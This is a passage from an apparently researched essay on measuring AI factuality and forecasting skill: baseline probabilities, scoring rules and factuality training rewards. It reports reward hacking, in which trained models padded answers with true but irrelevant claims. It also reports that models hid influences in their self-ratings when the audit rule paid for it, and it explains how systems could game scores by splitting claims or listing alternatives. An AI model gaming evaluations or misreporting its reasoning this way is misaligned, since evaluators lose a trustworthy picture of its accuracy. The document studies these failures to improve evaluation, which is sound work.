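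Even this doesn't isolate reasoning from knowledge. Bastani and colleagues note that the benchmark's own models use basic prompts and have no access to news. Traders have usually read the news, and a model that hasn't may reason well from old facts and still do badly. Metaculus's bots, many of which search for news before forecasting, caught up with professionals in 2026. This suggests that models do poorly without a market price partly because they lack access to news.

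Systems that do their own research may also add more information to the market price. Vaticinus found an average of 0.0040 nats for those that outside teams submitted to ForecastBench, but the average fell to about zero without the best round. The version of Cassi's system that leads on market questions dates from May 2026, when Vaticinus's data end, so it could have had little effect on that average. The system's adjusted score of −0.0220 can't come from copying prices alone, because copying even the due-date price would score zero.

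Beating the price doesn't prove good judgment about events either. Prices have known biases, such as being too high for long shots, and a formula can correct for these without using any information about the question. In one test, Vaticinus improved the market's Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047 this way. That gain of 0.009 is about two fifths of Cassi's lead over the market, although the questions were different.

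Deferring to a good price is often right, and the superforecaster who thought 36% was "about right" may have checked it carefully before agreeing. But the final number would be the same without any checking. A benchmark could distinguish checking the price from copying it by collecting one forecast before showing the price and another afterwards. The first would measure what the forecaster could work out alone, and the second would show whether the forecaster knew when to disagree with the market.

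## Whose expectations set the baseline

ForecastBench can use market prices as its baseline, but there is no market on whether a particular patient has high blood pressure. To score a claim like this by how much it tells us, an evaluator has to get the baseline probability q from past frequencies, a crowd, a language model or the reader's own knowledge. These sources can differ enough to reverse a result.

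### One diagnosis, four baselines

*Hypertension Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control Among Adults Age 18 and Older* (Fryar, Kit and colleagues, 2024) reports that 47.7% of US adults had high blood pressure in 2021–2023, as did 71.6% of those aged 60 and over. Suppose an AI system correctly says that a 70-year-old patient has high blood pressure. Someone who knows only that the patient is an adult learns 1.07 bits, but a doctor at a clinic for the elderly learns 0.48 bits, if the clinic's patients are typical of their age.

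The patient's file changes q again. If it records a diagnosis, the claim carries almost no information. If it doesn't, q is lower but still well above zero, because many people have high blood pressure without knowing it. Of 1,000 people aged 60 and over, 716 have the condition, and 73.7% of these, or 528, know about it. The other 188 don't know, and 284 people don't have the condition. If none of those 284 has a wrong diagnosis, 472 people have no diagnosis and 188 of them have high blood pressure, so q for a patient without a diagnosis is 40%.

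| What the reader knows | q for "has high blood pressure" | Bits if "has it" is true | Bits if "doesn't have it" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is a US adult | 47.7% | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| The patient is 60 or over | 71.6% | 0.48 | 1.82 |
| 60 or over, no diagnosis on file | 40% | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| Diagnosis on file | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 | Many |

Which of the two claims is more informative changes with every row. If one AI system correctly says that a patient has high blood pressure and another correctly says that a similar patient doesn't, which system gets more credit depends on the baseline.

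### Which group does a case belong to?

Frequencies are the natural source of q where good records exist, because anyone can check them. But every patient belongs to many groups, and the frequency differs between them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the *reference-class problem*. Using the narrowest group doesn't solve it, since a group that matches the patient in every way contains only the patient.

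Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a standard example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we treat him as a typical spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. A true statement that he failed to pay would therefore carry 0.014, 3.3 or 1.6 bits. (Taken literally, the numbers prove that Alfred did pay. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both. The example works if eleven people paid.)

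Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an evaluator can't avoid the problem by using degrees of belief instead of frequencies, because the other main interpretations of probability, including the subjective one, have versions of it. Someone forming a belief about Alfred still has to decide how much it matters that he is a scout.

Roth and Tolbert think the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two models both match the known frequencies for every age group but disagree about 1,000 patients, with one giving each a 30% chance of high blood pressure and the other 70%. Those patients are also a group, and if 65% of them turn out to have high blood pressure, the first model is badly wrong about them and its developers can correct it. Two models therefore can't both keep fitting the evidence while disagreeing widely about a large share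 of cases. This should reassure an evaluator who averages over thousands of claims and can find out which were true. It doesn't help decide how much credit a single claim deserves, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for individuals.

### How mixing groups creates skill

A baseline that is too broad can make a forecaster with no skill look excellent. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so the best anyone can do is quote each island's usual frequencies. In a simplified version of their example, the first island is warm on 90 days out of 100 and the second on 10. A forecaster gives a 90% chance of warm weather every day on the first island and 10% every day on the second.

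| Reference forecast | Forecaster's Brier score | Reference's Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each island's own rate | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| The rate for both islands together, 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The forecaster has no skill on either island but scores 0.64 when the evaluator pools them. If the islands were warm 99% and 1% of the time, the pooled score would be 0.96.

The Peirce score has the same flaw, even though it gives zero to anyone who always makes the same forecast. Someone who always says "warm" on the first island and "not warm" on the second scores zero on each island, but scores 0.8 when the islands are pooled, because the pooled hit rate is 90/100 and the pooled false alarm rate is 10/100.

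Hamill and Juras found the effect in real forecasts too. They scored 25 years of winter rainfall forecasts for the United States with a version of Gilbert's score that subtracts the hits expected by chance. With the whole country in one table, the forecasts scored 0.415. When they divided locations into six groups by how often it rained heavily and scored each group separately, the average was about 0.28.

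A medical program that reads only dates of birth would benefit in the same way. Suppose it is tested on equal numbers of people aged 18–39, of whom 23.4% have high blood pressure, and people aged 60 and over. If it quotes the rate for each age group, it gets a skill score of 0.23 against the overall rate. Whether it deserves any credit depends on the reader. Someone who didn't know the patients' ages would learn something from it, but their doctor wouldn't.

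To avoid crediting forecasts with skill they don't have, Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately, or choosing an event that is equally common in all of them, such as a temperature above the local median. They also advise checking that a forecast of the local average scores zero. AI evaluators could easily run this test on a benchmark that mixes topics.

### Prices and surveys

An evaluator who uses a market price doesn't have to choose a group, because each trader can use whatever evidence seems relevant. This makes a market price the best source of q for events that many people bet on, but few claims have one.

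Surveys can cover more claims, but they count people instead of measuring each person's confidence. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give an example based on a survey of American adults in which roughly 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% aren't sure. They object to treating these shares as probabilities because scientific evidence should count for more than the number of people who reject it. The shares are also a poor guide to what any one person would learn. With q = 0.8, "the Earth is round" carries 0.32 bits, but most people would learn nothing from it, and a convinced flat-earther who came to accept it would learn far more than that.

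### A sentence's probability is not a fact's

A language model can supply a baseline probability, q, for almost any claim. The most direct method is to read off the probability the model assigns to the sentence, but this measures how likely people are to write it, not how likely it is to be true.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two parts of a sentence's probability:

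P(sentence) = sum over all messages of P(message) × P(sentence given the message)

Here P(message) is the chance that somebody would express the message. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because people write more often about some man than about anyone called Cordelia, so the difference in probability isn't evidence about who went to the store.

People also tend to leave out what everyone knows. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

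A claim's score also depends on its wording and length. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" report the same result, but the model divides its probability between them. If each word has a probability of one quarter given the words before it, a five-word sentence carries 10 bits and a ten-word version of the same fact carries 20. *Shades of Zero* (2025) corrects for length by averaging over the pieces of text a model processes. But averages don't add, so the score for "March 1884" wouldn't equal the score for the year plus the score for the month.

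Related words can even lead a language model to give an impossible event a higher probability than an odd one. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "by the brake". In the hardest comparisons, every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. These models had not had the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

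That later training creates a different problem. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model rewarded for correct predictions should always say "heads", so the probability it assigns to that word should approach 100%. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model to state the probability in its answer. They concede that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but argue that further training can improve them.

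These objections apply to some language-model scores more than others. CORE uses a model trained to estimate how probable one claim is given another, so it doesn't rely on the raw probability of a sentence. GEM compares two probabilities for the same text, so much of the effect of wording and length cancels out.

### How well models know base rates

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten sets of US statistics, on subjects from drug use to household debt. A typical question was how likely a 16-year-old is to have used marijuana. A score of 100 meant the model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures, and zero meant they were no better than simple guesses, such as giving every answer the same probability.

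When the researchers read off the probabilities of the possible answers, the best open models scored 22 on simple questions and 17 on questions that combined several characteristics. When they asked for the probability directly, the best scores rose to 41 and 33. The higher scores support Wagner and Abend's advice, though they are still low.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. On 63 of the harder tasks, giving the overall US rate for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues say that if that score had counted as zero, all the models they tested would have scored close to zero. The models did better than someone with no information would have, but apparently no better than someone who had looked up the overall US rate for each task.

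Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, measured models' knowledge against small samples of real data. They asked for 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in print, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They concluded that a model's estimate was worth about five real cases. That isn't much, since a rate near one half has a standard error of about 22 percentage points in a sample of five. The results for o4-mini varied by subject:

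| Subject | Estimate closer than 5 cases | Estimate closer than 30 cases | Estimate plus 30 cases closer than the cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37.0% | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| Health | 74.3% | 37.8% | 50.4% |

For salaries and company finance, the models' estimates were still useful when combined with data. But the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so an evaluator couldn't easily tell which estimates to trust.

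Models estimate much better when they are given related figures. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated an AI agent's success rate on cybersecurity benchmarks from the results of other agents. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average calibration error of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore give the model relevant statistics where they exist, instead of relying on its memory.

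Asking a model to imagine a population seems riskier. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports 28,800 simulated responses from four models to a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The simulated scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high for every group that the researchers could compare with survey data. An evaluator who took q from these simulations would give too little credit for a correct diagnosis of depression.

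### What the reader already knows

If the aim is to measure what a reader learns, q should be the reader's own expectation. An evaluator can sometimes get it by asking the reader for a probability before showing the AI's answer. Otherwise someone has to guess it, and a model's expectations may not match a person's.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models estimated the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot. People averaged about 77%, GPT-4o 87% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 93%. A true statement that the man wasn't the pilot would provide 2.1 bits of information measured against the people's average, 3.0 against GPT-4o's and 3.9 against Claude's. Using the models' estimates as the baseline would overstate how much a typical participant learned from the statement, even if those estimates were closer to the real share of pilots who are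 men.

The people's answers also varied far more than Claude's, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points compared with 3.5. The same statement would carry 3.6 or 1.4 bits for readers one standard deviation either side of the people's average.

A hospital choosing a system for its own staff can use scores based on readers' knowledge, but a public ranking based on such scores is almost meaningless unless every system has the same readers.

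### Baselines that move

Any baseline can go out of date. Forecasters often use a 30-year average as the baseline, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, but the climate has warmed in the meantime. Barnston and colleagues (2010) found that seasonal temperature forecasts had more skill than rainfall forecasts, partly because they correctly predicted above-normal temperatures associated with the warming trend. Suppose a third of seasons were "above normal" in the baseline period but half are now. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance every time would get a Brier skill score of 0.10 against the old rate without studying any particular season.

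Definitions also change. Fryar and colleagues count a reading of 130/80 as high blood pressure, but earlier reports from the same agency used 140/90. An evaluator who took q from an older report and judged claims by the new definition would set the base rate too low and give too much credit for correct diagnoses.

An AI system can also change its own baseline. If a market prices an event at 50% and an AI system forecasts 70%, the forecast earns 0.49 bits against that price when the event happens. If traders copy the forecast and the evaluator uses the later price of 70% as the baseline, the forecast earns nothing, although the system supplied the information. Conversely, if a popular system gives a false date for Finley's first forecast, people become less likely to expect the true date, and the system can earn extra bits later by correcting its own error.

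The evaluator can prevent this by recording q before the system's release. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated, as the 30-year average did, so the evaluator has to update it from time to time and report the date of each update.

### Does an imperfect baseline beat none?

The usual argument against returning to raw accuracy, despite these problems, is that it has a baseline too, but an unstated one. Giving every true claim one point treats them all as equally probable beforehand, but "Biden is a human" was clearly more probable than a claim giving the year he won an election.

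For near-certain claims, even a poor estimate of q is a large improvement. If the true figure is 99.9% and the evaluator uses 99%, the claim earns 0.014 bits instead of 0.0014, and both are close enough to zero. A similar mistake matters much more for surprising claims, where using one in 100 instead of one in 1,000 reduces the credit from 10 bits to 6.6. A rough baseline is therefore good enough to remove the reward for stating the obvious, but not to rank surprising claims precisely.

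A bad baseline may be no better than none. The blood-pressure claim is worth 0.48 bits to the doctor at the clinic. An evaluator who used the rate for all adults would give it 1.07 bits, which is slightly further off than the 1 bit it would get if the evaluator treated every claim as a coin toss.

An explicit baseline is useful because other people can replace it. Plečko and colleagues published the result for the overall rate, so readers can see how much a weak baseline raises the models' scores. But an evaluator who is free to choose the baseline can also pick a flattering one after seeing the results. Evaluators could prevent this by publishing their choice beforehand, or by reporting how well a system would score if it only repeated each group's base rate.

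## What each score rewards when the AI chooses what to say

Even if evaluators agreed on the baseline probability of every claim, they would still have to choose a score. This choice matters most when a system picks its own claims, because the baseline and how the score uses it then determine which claims are worth making.

### Why a baseline can't reorder a fixed set of questions

Suppose several forecasters answer the same questions, and the evaluator subtracts a baseline score for each question. For every forecaster,

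adjusted total = original total − total of the baseline scores

The last term is the same for everyone, so it can't change the ranking. It can't change the best report either, because nothing a forecaster says affects the baseline score. Gneiting and Raftery give the general rule that a proper score stays proper when we add a quantity that depends only on the outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* adds that multiplying a proper score by a positive constant also keeps it proper. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* confirms that the ranking doesn't change on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where ranking systems by their lead over the market price gave exactly the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

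A prize for first place can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even when they can't choose the questions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) considers two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and one who believes it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% instead would raise that chance to 80%, because the first forecaster would then win if the event happens. Reporting 80% still gives the best expected score, but not the best chance of winning. Developers who care mainly about topping a leaderboard have the same reason to exaggerate.

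### When forecasters choose their questions

The proof fails when forecasters answer different questions, because the baseline total then differs between them. Suppose one forecaster copies accurate prices of 95% and another copies accurate prices of 50%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.25, although neither has added anything to the price. Subtracting the price's score gives both zero, which is correct.

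Without a baseline, forecasters can improve their average by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every event whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even when they know that probability exactly, because their expected score would be worse than 0.09. If the probability is between 30% and 70%, an honest answer is certain to make the average worse, since even the more favorable outcome gives a score above 0.3² = 0.09.

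Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Saying 0% improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. A good forecaster usually beats the crowd by much more than that, so answering would lower the forecaster's average lead.

Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes this reason to stay silent, but it can reward copying. Suppose two people give an event 20% and 60%, and a third submits the average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two have an average Brier score of 0.40, where lower is better, and the copier gets 0.36. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.20 and 0.16, so the copier leads by 0.04 either way. A forecaster then in the top 50 on Metaculus thought that copying the community's median on every question could get someone into the top 100 within a few months. The evaluator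 can remove this reward by comparing each forecaster's score with the score of the average forecast, instead of the average of everyone's scores.

Evaluators who select questions by how likely the events are can also make an informed forecaster score worse than someone who always says 50%, as *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated worlds, explains. Suppose simulated events happen 20% of the time, but the evaluator selects questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knows only the original rate and always says 20% will get an expected Brier score of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

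### Choosing one claim out of three

An invented example shows how much the score matters when an AI system can choose its claim. The system may tell a doctor one thing about a patient:

- A: the patient doesn't have a certain rare disease (p = 0.999, q = 0.999).
- B: the patient has high blood pressure (p = 0.9, q = 0.5).
- C: the patient has a different rare disease (p = 0.3, q = 0.001).

If the system's beliefs are accurate, the expected scores are:

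| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | **0.999** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | **0.001** | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus q | 0 | **0.40** | 0.299 |
| Improvement on the Brier score of q | 0 | **0.16** | 0.089 |
| Surprisal if true, nothing if false | 0.001 | 0.90 | **2.99** |
| Surprisal if true, the same amount lost if false | 0.001 | **0.80** | −3.99 |
| Log score relative to q | 0 | 0.53 | **2.11** |

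Scoring correctness alone makes A the best choice, although the doctor learns nothing new from A. The ordinary Brier score does the same, despite being a proper scoring rule.

Subtracting q means paying 1 − q for a true claim and charging q for a false one. The expected payment is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* derives the same formula for choosing between scientific hypotheses. The formula favours neither certainties nor contradictions, but it hardly penalizes an unlikely claim that turns out to be false. A false C loses only 0.001, and if the system had been 75% sure of B instead of 90%, C would have been the better choice.

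Giving true claims their surprisal and false claims zero is worse, because it makes C the best choice. C is probably false and would mislead a doctor who took it at face value. A claim with a baseline probability of one in a million would beat B even if the system thought it only 5% likely, since its expected score would be 0.05 × 19.9 = 1.0 bits.

If a false claim loses as many bits as it would have gained by being true, B is the best choice. More generally, the evaluator can subtract t/(1 − t) times the surprisal for a false claim, so that a claim has a positive expected score only if p is above t, as with a confidence target.

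The log score relative to q also favours C, but with better reason, since the system has to state how likely the claim is. Telling the doctor that the chance of a rare disease has risen from 0.1% to 30% could be very useful. If the system stated C at 99%, its expected score would fall from 2.11 bits to −1.66, and if it claimed certainty, its expected score would be minus infinity. However, stating C at 90% would still earn an expected 0.62 bits, more than an honest B. The system maximises its expected score on any given claim by stating its honest probability, but an exaggerated claim can still score higher than an honest statement of a different claim.

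The Brier and log scores disagree about B and C, although both are proper. Reporting p instead of q improves the expected Brier score by (p − q)², so a move from 50% to 90% earns more than a move from 0.1% to 30%. The log score gives more credit for the second move because that move multiplies the probability of disease by 300. A proper score rewards the system for reporting its honest probability for a claim, but being proper doesn't determine which claim the system should make. An evaluator who gives credit for surprise therefore needs to penalize errors enough or require honest probabilities, and still has to decide which kinds of information matter most.

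Free choice also makes mistakes in q more serious. When the questions are fixed, these mistakes change every forecaster's total equally, but a system that picks its claims can look for them. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives 999 obvious claims a baseline of 99.9% but gives another equally obvious claim 1%. A system that finds the mistake earns about 6.6 bits for telling the reader nothing new. Evaluators could limit the damage by capping the credit for a single claim and rechecking the baselines of the claims that earn the most.

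### Splitting, joining, listing and repeating

An AI system that writes its own answer also decides how to divide it into claims. Suppose it has two independent claims like B, each with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. It can make them separately or join them into one claim with p = 0.81 and q = 0.25:

| Total expected score | Separate | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Number of correct claims | 1.80 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus q | 0.80 | 0.56 |
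| Surprisal if true, nothing if false | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Surprisal if true, the same amount lost if false | 1.60 | 1.24 |
| Log score relative to q | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Most of the scores reward splitting a joined claim into separate ones. Subtracting q does so partly because it counts some content twice. If two independent claims each have q = 1/2, each rules out half of the possibilities, but a quarter of the possibilities are ruled out by both. Carnap and Bar-Hillel show that content, 1 − q, adds up only when there is no such overlap. With surprisal, the two claims earn 2 bits if both are true, whether they are separate or joined. If one is false, they earn 1 bit when separate and nothing when joined.

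The log score, by contrast, gives the same total whether a forecaster splits or joins independent predictions, as Greenberg (2018) notes in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. The joined figure in the table assumes that the system states a probability for each of the four combinations. If the system gives only an 81% probability that both claims are true, it earns 1.00 bits, because it hasn't said which claim is likely to be wrong if they aren't both true.

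*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) uses a similar requirement to single out the logarithm among scores that depend only on the probability given to what happened. One step of its proof wrongly excludes the Brier score on yes-or-no questions, but the result follows from the requirement without that step. The paper also shows that if the forecaster uses their evidence correctly, the average gain over q is the mutual information between that evidence and the outcome.

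Factual precision rewards splitting safe claims and joining doubtful ones. Suppose an answer has six certain claims and four independent claims that each have a 50% chance of being true. Its expected precision is 8/10 = 80%. Joining the four doubtful claims produces one claim with about a 6% chance of being true, but raises the expected precision to 87% because the answer can now contain at most one error. Splitting each certain claim in two raises it further, to 93%.

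Listing every alternative is a more extreme form of splitting. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 employees committed a fraud, and the AI system has no idea who. If true claims earn their surprisal and false ones score zero, the system can accuse all 1,000 and earn about 10 bits. Under correctness minus q, its total is zero, because the correct accusation earns 0.999 and the other 999 lose 0.001 each. Models can learn to do this. The repetitive training examples that Jiang and colleagues wrote for their test of CORE included lists of alternatives for uncertain facts.

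Repeating a claim doubles its contribution to any total unless the evaluator removes the duplicate or updates q. If the reader accepts the system's 90% for B, then q for a repetition is also 90%, and the log score relative to q gives it nothing. Raising the probability in stages doesn't help either. Moving from 50% to 70% and then to 90% earns

log₂(0.7/0.5) + log₂(0.9/0.7) = log₂(0.9/0.5)

if the claim is true, which is the same as moving there at once.

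### How a ratio can reward misreporting

Meteorologists say a forecaster is *hedging* when they report something other than their belief. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) points out that, on this definition, every yes-or-no forecast is hedged unless the forecaster is certain. Finley had to hedge because he could not say "28%". Forecasters who can state probabilities may still have a reason to hedge if the evaluator divides by a reference score.

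In 1973, Murphy showed that two such skill scores were improper. One calculates a ratio for each forecast, which can encourage a lot of hedging. Suppose the base rate is 10% and a forecaster believes that an event is 30% likely. The reference forecast's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the same error count 81 times as much if the event doesn't happen. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%, which hides their belief that the event is more likely than usual.

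The other, the Brier skill score, uses averages and causes much less hedging. Suppose a round has four questions and the evaluator calculates the base rate from their outcomes. Of the first three events, one happened and two didn't, and a forecaster thinks the fourth is 50% likely. The base rate scores 0.25 if the fourth event happens and 0.1875 if it doesn't. Dividing by the smaller number makes an error count a third more, so the best report is 43%.

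If there were 100 questions and 33 of the first 99 events had happened, the best report would be 49.6%. This agrees with Murphy's finding that the second score is approximately proper for 100 or more forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008) that taking the base rate from other data solves the problem for small samples too, because the denominator is then a constant. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes another solution, by Winkler, which divides each forecast's improvement by a weight that depends on the forecast and the base rate but not on the outcome.

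Jolliffe and Stephenson also show that a score for probabilities can't be both equitable and strictly proper. An equitable score can't favour one constant forecast over another, but a strictly proper score has to favour 10% over 50% when the forecaster knows only that an event happens 10% of the time. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* describes scores that are equitable and proper, but not strictly proper, so a dishonest report can sometimes do as well as an honest one. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider honesty more important than equitability. They suggest crediting a forecaster with skill only if its score beats the best score an unskilled forecast could get.

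### When the report decides what gets checked

Even a strictly proper score can fail if what a system reports affects which parts of the report the evaluator checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied this with models that answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. To check a rating, the evaluator replaced that part three times and penalized the model by the squared difference between its rating and the share of replacements that changed the answer.

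Honest ratings score best if the chance of a check doesn't depend on them. But checking costs money, so an evaluator might mostly check the parts the model rated most important. Suppose replacing one part changes the answer half the time. An honest rating of 0.5 would lose the model 0.083 points per check on average, because the share of changed answers in three trials is never exactly one half. A rating of zero would be less accurate, but the evaluator wouldn't check it, so the model would lose nothing.

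Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the highest reward. When the evaluator checked parts in proportion to their ratings, the agent gave zero to 36.9% of the parts it should have rated higher. A bonus for each verified part made it exaggerate instead, rating parts that had no influence at about 0.39. When the evaluator assigned 10% of the checks without looking at the ratings, about 98% of the reports were truthful. This remedy worked equally well with the log score.

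I think 10% could be too little in other settings. Suppose a question has five parts, only one matters, and replacing it changes the answer half the time. If the evaluator can check only one part, with three trials, honest ratings score better than rating everything zero only when more than 62.5% of the checks ignore the ratings. With 30 trials per check, the threshold falls to about 14%. The experiments probably needed a smaller share because most parts either always changed the answer or never did, so there was little noise to avoid.

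Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial language models. When they listed the expected payment for each report, the models nearly always hid influences if that paid more and told the truth if honesty paid more. The models adapted much less when they had only a description of the checking policy.

A fact-checker who looks only at the boldest claims in an answer could create a similar incentive, because a model could present its doubtful claims as minor details. Checking a random sample of all the claims would weaken that incentive.

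| Score or rule | Behaviour it rewards | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are correct | Stating the obvious, splitting safe claims and joining doubtful ones | Fix the questions, or remove trivial and repeated claims |
| Average Brier or log score | Answering only easy questions | Require an answer to every question |
| Total lead over other forecasters' average score | Copying the crowd | Compare with the score of the crowd's average forecast |
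| Correctness minus q | Splitting claims, and some long shots | Fix how claims are divided and charge more for errors |
| Surprisal paid only for true claims | Making long shots and listing every alternative | Charge for false claims |
| Log score relative to q | Stating honest probabilities where they differ most from q | Update q after each claim and check it for mistakes |
| Ratio skill score with the sample's own base rate | Shading probabilities, especially in small samples | Take the base rate from other data |
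| Prize for the highest score | Exaggerating to win | Pay every forecaster according to its score |
| Checks that depend on the report | Playing down whatever the evaluator would check | Choose enough of the checks independently of the report |

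## What models learned when trained on these scores

Developers can also use a score as a training reward. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Any weakness in the score then matters much more, because the model may learn to exploit it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it raises the training score without producing the improvement the developers wanted.

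### Paying for true claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to make long answers from a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more accurate. They counted true claims with *VERISCORE*, Song and colleagues' claim-checking program. It needed about two minutes per answer, so they first built a version that takes less than five seconds. If an answer makes T claims and F of them are true, the reward is

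F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

Here W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three parts reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. They trained the model with several sets of weights on about 4,000 questions and tested the results on six other sets of questions. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the original model's:

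| Parts of the reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims per answer | Other claims per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
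| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by about 25 points, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. When a small reward for detail was added, the model had the best precision in the table but the worst record in GPT-4o's comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that it was adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then giving many correct facts about immigration law. Jiang and colleagues had to train their models on padded biographies to get similar padding, but here the reward alone produced it.

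The precision reward didn't make answers shorter, probably in part because of the 1 in the denominator, which is there to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer with one claim, if true, earns 1/2, while one with ten true claims earns 10/11 and one with fifty earns 50/51, so the model gains by saying more even when λ is zero. Padding also raises the reward. An answer with six true claims out of ten earns 0.55, and adding ten obvious true claims raises this to 0.76.

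The detail reward may not fully explain the drop from 43.5% to 36.9%. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 true claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the gain in precision between those two rows adds about 0.05. Part of the drop could also be chance, since the table has only one result for each set of weights. The evidence against a large detail reward is stronger. With the relevance judge, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added 15 true claims per answer and cut the share of comparisons won from 54.4% to 45.7%.

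Adding the relevance judge lowered precision by less than two points. An answer that won the judge's comparison gained 0.1, as much as it would from ten points of precision, and this was apparently enough to keep most answers on the subject. The researchers deliberately used a weaker judge in training than in the final test, so the model hadn't simply learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. But no people checked the answers, and different language models may rate the same kinds of answer highly.

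### When one false claim costs the whole reward

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter reward. A long answer earned one point if a judge found support for every claim in it, and nothing if even one claim failed. It could also lose up to 0.2 points for giving little information and 0.2 for bad formatting. These are the results for one of their two models, Qwen3-4B, with the numbers of true and false claims calculated from the averages they report:

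| Test | Answers with every claim supported | True claims per answer | False or unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 47.1% → 79.4% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| *FActScore* biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact, on many topics | 38.0% → 73.0% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

Errors fell sharply on all three tests, but on questions about a document, the model also stopped giving nearly half of the true information it used to give. The biographies appear to contain more true claims and far fewer false ones, but the rise from 5.0% to 44.2% is misleading because Wang and colleagues counted refusals as correct answers. The trained model refused about 30% of the biographies, so refusals could account for about 30 of the 44.2 points.

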